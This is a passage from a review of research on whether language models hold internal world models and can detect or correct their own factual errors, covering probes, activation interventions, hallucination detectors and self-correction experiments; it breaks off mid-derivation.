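A high probe score shows that the activations contain the information, but the same information may be recoverable from the input text alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the scores in several published studies the text could explain. One study had used probes to recover the coordinates of named places from the activations of the language model Llama-2. A program given only short letter sequences from the names scored 0.61 for places around the world, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The probes recovered 63% to 77% of what the program missed, so Llama-2 had learned some geography that spelling doesn't reveal. For places within New York City, the probes did no better than the program.

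A probe also can't show whether the network uses the information when it writes. To test that, researchers change the activations, let the network continue and see whether its output changes as expected. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento".

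An intervention is stronger evidence than a probe because it changes only one internal quantity while the text and the network stay the same, as in a controlled experiment. It can still mislead if the change is large enough to put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers often compare the result with that of a random change of the same size.

### A board inside a game model

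The first clear test of whether next-token training can produce a model of a world used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A player therefore has to know the current colour of each disc to work out the legal moves, and those colours depend on all the moves so far.

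Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained another copy without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network could not have relied on memorised games.

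A nonlinear probe misread as few as 1.7% of the board's squares, while the same kind of probe misread about a quarter of them in an untrained network. But a nonlinear probe can do some computation of its own, and the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it might work out the board from a record of the moves.

The intervention makes that explanation unlikely. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, where the average was 0.06.

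Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found a simpler code (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). The network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, not as black or white. With this code, a linear probe can read the board, and adding a vector to the activations is enough to change the predicted moves. Garg compared this probe with a program that knew who had placed each disc but ignored every later change of colour. The program got 81% of the squares right and the probe 99%. A linear probe for black and white got only 74%, less than the program got without using the network's activations.

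Othello-GPT is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that a system trained only on form produces its output without a model of the world. It does not refute Bender and Koller's point about reference, because nothing connects the network's "D6" to a square on a physical board.

### How coherent the learned world is

A network can predict legal moves well with a poor model of the game or none at all. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, each 1,000 squares high. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

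The researchers proposed two stricter tests. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. The second checks whether, when two sequences lead to different situations, the model allows the continuations that distinguish them. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan and applied both tests. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with distances varied to imitate traffic, and some from random walks through the streets. The table gives the results of the first test, a linear probe, and a trial in which the researchers replaced one turn in ten with another legal turn.

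| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Score for treating the same place alike (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest, varied for traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

When there were no detours, at least 96% of each model's routes were valid. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

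Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well. The version trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. Ordinary text is probably more like the championship games, because people write about a narrow selection of what could happen. In a test with full language models, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, the further clues it accepted often depended on which set it had been given, and it scored only 0.21 for treating the two sets alike.

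Later work has not settled the matter. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and reported recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how models extrapolate from a small amount of new data and found that Othello models tend to rely on which moves are legal next. Different boards can have the same legal next moves, so a model that relies on those moves may confuse the boards.

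Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers have converged on defining a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. A network can meet that definition and still fail on a journey with an unusual turn. Factual reliability therefore depends less on whether a language model has a world model than on whether that world model stays accurate in situations the training text seldom covers.

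### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model that writes one token at a time could still prepare for later words. Lindsey and colleagues looked for this in rhyming couplets. They built a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku from about 30 million features, which are patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the copy to trace which features led to a word, then tested the explanation by intervening in the original model.

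In one couplet, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They also injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the injected word. For example, when they injected "green" after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". The new line didn't rhyme, but it was grammatical and led naturally to the last word.

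In the carrot poem, the change worked only at the line break, which suggests the network made the choice there. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their features missed some of the plans.

*What's the plan?* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which researchers add a vector to the activations at a single token and check whether the output changes several words later. They used it on open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, testing nouns that answer questions as well as rhymes. Planning of this kind is hard to reconcile with the view that each generated word depends only on the few before it. But it doesn't make an answer more likely to be true, because a network asked for the capital of Australia can prepare a sentence that leads to "Sydney" just as well as one that leads to "Canberra".

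### Declining unless a name is familiar

Lindsey and colleagues also found a mechanism that comes closer to a check. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model apparently had no information about that name, and it said it could not find a record of him. But when they gave it the start of a sentence, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". The refusal to guess therefore seems to come from post-training.

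In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A second group, which responds to unfamiliar names, strengthens the first. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both groups, so the model can answer "Basketball" when asked what sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for the unfamiliar name Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

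The same mechanism can cause a hallucination. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Lindsey and colleagues' account of the error goes as follows:

1. The question activates the "can't answer" features, as any question does.
2. Karpathy's name is familiar, so it activates some of the known-entity and known-answer features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's name does.
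3. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, although the model has no reliable memory of a paper by Karpathy.
4. Nothing now favours declining, and the network produces the title that best fits what it has learned about him, which is that he works on deep learning.

When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-answer features, the "can't answer" features recovered and the model eventually declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

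The circuit influences what the model writes, so it counts as a check within the network's computation. But it tests whether the subject is familiar before the model has produced an answer, and it cannot reject a particular title as false. It works only to the extent that the model's familiarity with a person predicts whether it knows the fact in question.

This account is probably incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activations. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are cases where it worked.

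Work on other models supports the main idea. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched the activations for directions, which are fixed patterns that researchers can add or remove, that separated the two groups. The best directions worked for all four kinds of entity. The direction for unknown entities responded to names such as "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan", while the one for known entities responded to the correct names.

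To intervene, the researchers added a multiple of a direction *d* to the activations *x*:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d$$

Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions. Removing that direction from the network greatly reduced refusals, while adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly. Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some components of the network fetch facts by attending to the name in the question, and the "unknown" direction weakens that attention.

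They had found the directions in the version of the model without post-training, which suggests that pretraining produces the recognition signal and post-training connects it to refusal. The connection is imperfect, since when asked whether it was sure that it knew an entity, the smaller model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities.

### Predicting errors from activations

A signal tied to the answer itself would be more useful than one tied to the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one just before the answer began, using only questions that the model had tried to answer. They found a direction that is also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly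 chosen right one 73% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a probe that scores each token while a model writes a long answer. To create training data, they had models write detailed answers full of names, dates and citations. Another model then searched the web and marked which of these details it could confirm. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The second version of the probe adds small trainable parts to the network, which improve detection but can change the text the model writes.

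| Test | AUC, linear probe | AUC, with added parts | Errors caught at 10% false alarms, with added parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

On the long factual answers, a method that compares repeated samples reached only 0.71. The probe seems to detect more than made-up names, because its training data contained no medical or mathematical test questions and the mathematical solutions contain hardly any names to invent. Probes trained only on trivia worked less well. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, they scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

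The probes are less useful in practice than these scores suggest. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 names, of which 100 are invented. A probe that catches 72% of the invented names and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones will flag 72 invented names and 90 real ones, so more than half of its warnings will be wrong. The labels also contain errors. When Obeso and colleagues planted known mistakes in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Many false statements, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", contain no invented names. The method was not designed to catch these, although it catches some of them.

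A probe trained on one model also worked on text by other models, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whether answers are grounded in their sources, since its probes read only a separate observer model, not the one that wrote the text. However, the probe's F1 score fell from 0.76 to about 0.40 for two writing models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of cases. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right. If another network can detect most of the errors by reading the text, much of the signal can't be private knowledge that the writing model fails to report.

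### When a signal becomes a check

None of these probe scores shows that a network uses the signal when it writes. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), researchers asked a model for the capitals of invented countries such as Norlandia. One direction in the activations perfectly separated invented places from real ones, but its direct effect on the output was to make the words of a refusal less likely and a fabricated answer more likely. A much larger part of the activations served mainly to copy the invented name into the answer.

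This doesn't contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who found a direction that does cause refusals. The direction that best separates two groups of inputs may not be the one that affects the output, and only an intervention can show whether it does.

*Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model failed to produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts, although a scoring method that read its activations ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. In these cases, the network contains the information, but ordinary sampling doesn't use it. Such cases may be unusual, since *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that hidden states mostly don't contain more knowledge than the model's answers show.

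Developers can turn a signal into a check by having a program act on it. Obeso and colleagues tested this on short factual questions, with a program that stopped the answer and replaced it with "I don't know" whenever the probe's score for a token exceeded a threshold. Without the program, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers don't consider the method ready for practical use. Developers can also train the model itself to act on signs of uncertainty.

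### Truth, familiarity and common belief

Probes that seem to detect truth may be detecting something that usually goes with it, such as whether a statement sounds familiar, whether its words often occur together, or whether most people who write about the subject agree with it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. This matters in cases like the Karpathy example, where the model recalled real knowledge about him and used it to give a wrong answer.

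Some evidence contradicts the simplest version of the objection, that probes only pick up wording. Garg rechecked truth probes that other researchers had trained on statements comparing numbers. On statements about Spanish–English translations, the probes were 97% accurate, while a program that learned only from the wording was 49% accurate, no better than chance. Other probes, trained on statements about cities and their negations, were 96% to 99% accurate on negated translations. Negation helps separate truth from word association because a statement such as "The Spanish word 'gato' does not mean 'cat'" is false even though it contains two closely associated words.

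These tests can't distinguish truth from common belief, because almost everyone who writes about the meaning of "gato" gets it right. Separating the two requires falsehoods that many people have believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used statements that people of an earlier era accepted. One probe distinguished these from statements that were false even by that era's standards. The direction it used was nearly unrelated to the truth probe's, which suggests that being believed and being true leave different traces in the model, at least in this case. But the researchers acknowledge that their truth probe may still track coherence or likelihood.

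The results also depend on which statements researchers test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models with statements that were true, false or neither. Common probing methods did not find a reliable direction for truth that carried over to new settings, and they sometimes did worse than asking the model. The activations also contained a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. A probe with only two labels has to assign one of them even to statements that are neither true nor false, so a high score on clear-cut facts is weak evidence of how it will label a claim about a person who doesn't exist.

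## Experiments in which a model rechecks its own answer

Anyone with a chatbot can show the model its own answer and ask it to look for mistakes. This is simpler than using a probe as a check, which requires the network's activations and labelled examples. Researchers call the review intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new information for it, such as a document, a test result or a hint that the answer is wrong. The review can still help, because the model can now read a finished answer and do more computation, but it may also lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

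### Feedback on a draft

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a model write a draft, then write feedback on it and revise it for up to four rounds. In one example, the model first wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time. It then wrote feedback that this was slow and suggested the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which it used in the next version.

When GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 rechecked and revised their own answers on seven tasks, their scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. Most of the tasks concerned qualities such as readable code or engaging dialogue. School arithmetic was the only task with a single right answer, and its scores rose by at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT found no problem with 94% of its arithmetic solutions. Since about a quarter of them were wrong, it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Arithmetic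 scores rose by more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

### Turning a draft into questions

A general request for feedback doesn't tell the model what to check. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a more specific method with four steps:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
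2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes account of any disagreement between the draft and the answers from step 3.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, it answered Chicago and Boston. The revised list began with Donald Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez instead.

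Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several versions of step 3 with Llama 65B, an open model without post-training. In the simplest version, the model could still see its draft while it answered the questions, which made it likely to repeat the draft's errors. In another, it answered each question in a separate prompt that left out the draft. In a third, it also explicitly compared each answer with the draft. The table gives the results for short biographies, for which a second language model with access to reference documents estimated the share of correct facts.

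| Version | Correct facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Draft visible during the questions | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Separate questions, draft hidden | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Separate questions and explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns shows roughly what changed. The best version reduced false facts per biography from about 7.3 to 3.5, while correct ones fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. The method therefore worked mainly by removing errors rather than replacing them with correct facts.

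On list questions, such as naming politicians born in a given city, the share of correct names rose from 17% to 36% after the model rechecked its draft. The average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68. The average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, so a user who wants a complete list might prefer the draft.

The model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, although only about 17% of the names in its draft lists were right. The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't directly measure how much better the model is at checking facts than at producing them. But they show that it could often supply a fact that contradicted its own list. Questions such as "Where was she born?" worked slightly better than yes/no questions, and in a few examples ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggested.

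All the answers in step 3 come from the same network as the draft. If the model has learned a wrong birthplace, it will probably give that birthplace again and confirm the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for engineering, where answers often depend on detailed and recent information. Dhuliawala and colleagues' own results are consistent with the objection, since PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searched for sources, still did better than their method on very rare facts.

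### When the answer key decides when to stop

Other early experiments reported large gains on reasoning problems. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some of these experiments stopped asking the model for revisions as soon as its answer matched the answer key. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure, then ran it without the key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers after up to two rounds of review. The GPT-4 results come from samples of 200 questions.

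| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, with the key | Reviewed, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

When the answer key is used to choose which answers to review, right answers are left alone, so accuracy can only stay the same or rise. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a program that picked a new option at random whenever its answer was wrong would go from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds. GPT-3.5's 89.7% is therefore hardly evidence that it could find its own mistakes.

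The losses without the answer key partly reflect the wording of the request. One prompt included the instruction to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. GPT-3.5 had correctly calculated that a month's yogurt cost $75, but after this prompt it reported a mistake in the calculation. When Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, it lost only half a point on each test after two rounds, or one question in 200. Llama-2 still lost about 20 points on each, and none of the models gained from the review.

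Huang and colleagues found another problem with earlier comparisons. Reviewing an answer requires extra calls to the model, and those calls might be more useful for solving the problem again from scratch. On the arithmetic test, they had three copies of a model criticise one another's answers for two rounds, which used nine responses per problem and scored 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

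The second problem was that a feedback prompt can contain instructions missing from the first prompt. One Self-Refine task required the model to use 20 to 30 given words, but the original first prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them. Coverage rose from 44% to 67% after a feedback step that required the missing words. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

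### Recoveries and harmful flips

A review can turn a wrong answer right (a recovery) or a right answer wrong (a harmful flip), and the change in accuracy combines both effects. Let *A* be the share of first answers that are right. The recovery rate *r* is the share of wrong first answers that the review corrects, and the harm rate *h* is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong.

Out of *N* questions, the model first gets *AN* right and (1 − *A*)*N* wrong. The review then adds *r*(1 − *A*)*N* right answers and removes *hAN* of them. Dividing the difference by *N* gives

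$$\text{change in accuracy}=(1-A)\,r-A\,h$$

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, used this formula to study 29 open models. The tests were BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), GSM8K (the school arithmetic problems that Huang and colleagues also used) and Corr2Cause (whether stated correlations support a causal claim). Not every model took every test, so the study covered 82 combinations of model and test.

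| Test | Combinations | Accuracy fell | No change | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 3 | 14 |

One of the largest gains was that of Llama-3.1-8B on the arithmetic test. It first got 230 of 1,319 problems right, or 17.4%. The review corrected 381 of the 1,089 wrong answers (35.0%) and spoiled 44 of the 230 right ones (19.1%). The formula gives

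$$0.8256\times0.3499-0.1744\times0.1913\approx0.2555$$

which is a gain of about 25.5 percentage points. Now suppose that a model with the same two rates started at 90% accuracy:

$$0.10\times0.350-0.90\times0.191\approx-0.137$$

The same review would now lose 13.7 points, because there are few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. At these rates, a review helps only if the accuracy of the first answers is below *r*/(*r* + *h*), or about 65%. For a review to help at 90% accuracy with the same recovery rate, the harm rate would have to be below 3.9%.

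A model that starts at 90% would probably have different rates from Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length, started at 79.5% on the same test. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 48.1% of the wrong ones and made only 4.2% of the right ones wrong, which raised its score by 6.5 points. The formula therefore can't predict how a new model will respond to a review, but it shows why a low harm rate matters more as models improve.

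Some first-pass scores in Zhang's study are surprisingly low. Llama-3.1-70B got only 35.5% of the arithmetic problems right, while the older Llama-2-70B got 62% in Huang and colleagues' sample of the same test. One possible reason is that a token limit cut some answers short. In an arithmetic run that Zhang audited in detail, another model had a limit of 256 tokens per answer. If other models had similar limits, some of the recoveries may come from finishing incomplete first answers.

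Other results may reflect how the answers were formatted. Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on the yes/no questions, much worse than random guessing. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the scoring program can't read it, so a change in format could have caused much of this drop. Zhang also warns that the procedure varied between models, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

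In a more controlled experiment, Zhang kept the first answers of 11 models on BoolQ fixed and varied only the wording of the request for a review. Average accuracy fell with all five wordings, but least when the request was neutral. Wordings that pushed the model to switch answers added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

A program could also decide which answers to review, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective review raised it to 86.0%. With another Qwen model on Corr2Cause, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective review produced none of that gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show whether every program's training questions were separate from its test questions.

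### Answers that are easy to check

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "*x*₁ is true or *x*₂ is false", and the model has to make each variable true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution may require a long search, but checking one takes only a single pass through the list.

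The researchers tested five models on these puzzles and on other tasks, including short-answer questions from a hard reasoning test and expert-level multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the review.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Short-answer reasoning | Expert multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
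| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

(The Gemini Pro results in the last column are from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others are from Gemini 3 Pro Preview.)

On the logic puzzles, the review removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. Gains were smaller on most other tasks, and models changed right answers to wrong ones more often. On multiple-choice questions from the reasoning test, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from wrong to right on 12.75% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13.25%.

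To test whether ease of checking explained the difference, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate it from 1 to 100 for 23 sub-tasks of the reasoning test. The rank correlation between these ratings and the average gain was 0.65, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. Counting objects was rated 70 and gained 10.1 points, while recommending a film was rated 8 and lost 4.3. One exception was zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a set of clues. They were rated only 36 but gained the most, 16.2 points. The correlation was also weaker for most individual models, and only 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro.

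Many factual questions are hard to check in this sense. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" doesn't break any condition stated in the question, so without outside information the model can only compare the sentence with what it remembers. The score on a sub-task of sports questions, which had a rating of 17, fell 2.5 points after review.

The result for the logic puzzles is strong evidence that review can work, but part of the gain may have another cause. The review prompt included instructions to go through the conditions one by one and an explanation of how to evaluate each. The first prompt contained less guidance and no instruction to make such a check. Stav and colleagues write that their review prompts added no information about the task, but a checking procedure can help without adding any. They also didn't compare the review with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation.

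### Errors that survive a review

As models improve, their remaining errors may become harder to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 of the more complex school arithmetic problems, then asked each model to check the solutions it had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, which had solved 94% of the problems, corrected 5 of its 30 errors, or 16.7%. GPT-3.5, which had solved 66%, corrected 27% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku, which had solved 70%, corrected 29%.

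Li suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. A model can correct a slip in multiplication by redoing the calculation, but if it has misread the problem, it may misread it again. About three-quarters of DeepSeek's errors were of this deeper kind, in the logic or set-up of the problem, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's. But each model classified its own errors, and a model that has misunderstood a problem can't reliably identify its mistake.

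With only 30 errors, the difference could also be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. Stav and colleagues' results are mixed. On the short-answer reasoning questions, the review corrected about 9% of Gemini Pro's errors and 14% to 24% of the other models' errors. On the logic puzzles, it corrected all of Gemini Pro's errors, but there were only about seven.

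Li's experiment also measured how well the models could recognise their errors. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong when asked to judge them, yet it corrected 29% when asked to check and fix them. Up to three rounds of review raised the share corrected to 61%. These results suggest that much of what looks like error-finding is a fresh attempt that happens to go better. Li asked for corrections only to wrong answers, so the experiment didn't measure how often review makes a correct answer wrong, and its figures don't show how review would affect overall accuracy.

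### Comparing repeated answers

If a model often gives different answers when asked the same question again, the disagreement can be a warning that those answers are unreliable. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced a check based on this idea. A model trained on a lot of text about the footballer Lionel Messi will describe his profession the same way almost every time. If asked about an unspecified John Smith, it may describe him as a carpenter in one answer and a lawyer in the next.

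SelfCheckGPT generates 20 more answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original answer with them. In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each new answer supports the sentence. The sentence's score is the share of new answers that don't support it, so a sentence giving a birth date that only 5 of the 20 support would score 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3. Human annotators had marked 73% of the sentences as at least partly wrong. The test measured average precision, which is high when the sentences a method ranks as most suspicious are wrong. The method scored 93.4 out of 100, compared with 87.5 for the best measure that used GPT-3's own token probabilities. Random ranking would score 73, the percentage of sentences that were wrong. For picking out the correct sentences, the method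 scored 67.1 and random ranking 27.0. A newer detector, *SelfCheck-Eval*, includes a module that compares how often an answer's words and their close synonyms occur in the samples.

Different wordings can make answers look as if they disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning before they measured the disagreement. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" therefore count as one answer. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group *c*, a simple version of semantic entropy is

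$$SE=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. The table applies the formula to ten invented answers to the question about Australia's capital.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Most common answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 0.90 | yes |
| 10 Canberra, each worded differently | 0 | yes |
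| 10 Sydney | 0 | no |

Counting each wording in the second row as a separate answer would give an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, even though all ten state the same fact. The first row shows that high entropy does not prove that an answer is wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google search questions and simple arithmetic, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. A system that used semantic entropy to refuse the most uncertain questions would be more accurate on those it answered. The grouping sometimes went wrong. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so the method flagged a correct date.

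These methods test consistency, so they miss an error that the model makes every time, as in the third row of the table. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but not misconceptions learned from training data or systematic mistakes in reasoning. Majority voting also fails to correct repeated errors, because it selects the answer the model gives most often.

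*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that consistent errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models grew. All four types of detector it tested had clear trouble catching them. Adding a probe that used a second model improved detection, presumably because two models don't make all the same errors.

### Models that check while they reason

Reasoning models complicate all of these trials, because they may have corrected several mistakes before giving their first answer. The trial then measures only the effect of one more check. If accuracy hardly changes, the model may be bad at checking or may already have found every error it can, and comparing its answers before and after the review can't show which. Stav and colleagues mention the second possibility as one explanation for Gemini Pro's small gains. Zhang's study includes reasoning models and has the same limitation. It also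 cut some of them off before they finished, and one reached its token limit on about half of its first attempts at the arithmetic problems.

*First Try Matters* (2025) located the first complete answer in the written reasoning of eight models and tracked whether later reflection changed it. In most cases, fewer than 2% of the later reflections turned a wrong answer right, and final accuracy depended mainly on whether the first complete answer was right. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

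This suggests that much of the visible rechecking only confirms an answer the model has already reached. But the count leaves out mistakes that a model notices and fixes before it has a complete answer. That may matter most on the harder competition problems, where the models did more work before first giving an answer. To measure the value of those earlier checks, researchers would have to remove them from the working and see whether the model still reached the right answer. Trials of an unchanged model also don't show how much training it to check its work could improve its checking.

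## Recognising a fact versus producing it, and training models to check

When a model rechecks a remembered fact, it uses the same parameters that produced the answer. The check could still catch an error, because recognising an answer may take less knowledge than producing one. People who can't recall an actor's name can often pick it out of a list at once. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Training a model to check its memory would achieve little if there were no such gap for facts.

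### Checking a puzzle and checking a memory

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap by having models filter their own answers. A model answered each question 128 times and then judged every answer. The gap was the accuracy of the answers that passed minus the accuracy of all the answers. If *A* is the share of answers that are right, and the model accepts a share *a* of the right ones and a share *b* of the wrong ones, then

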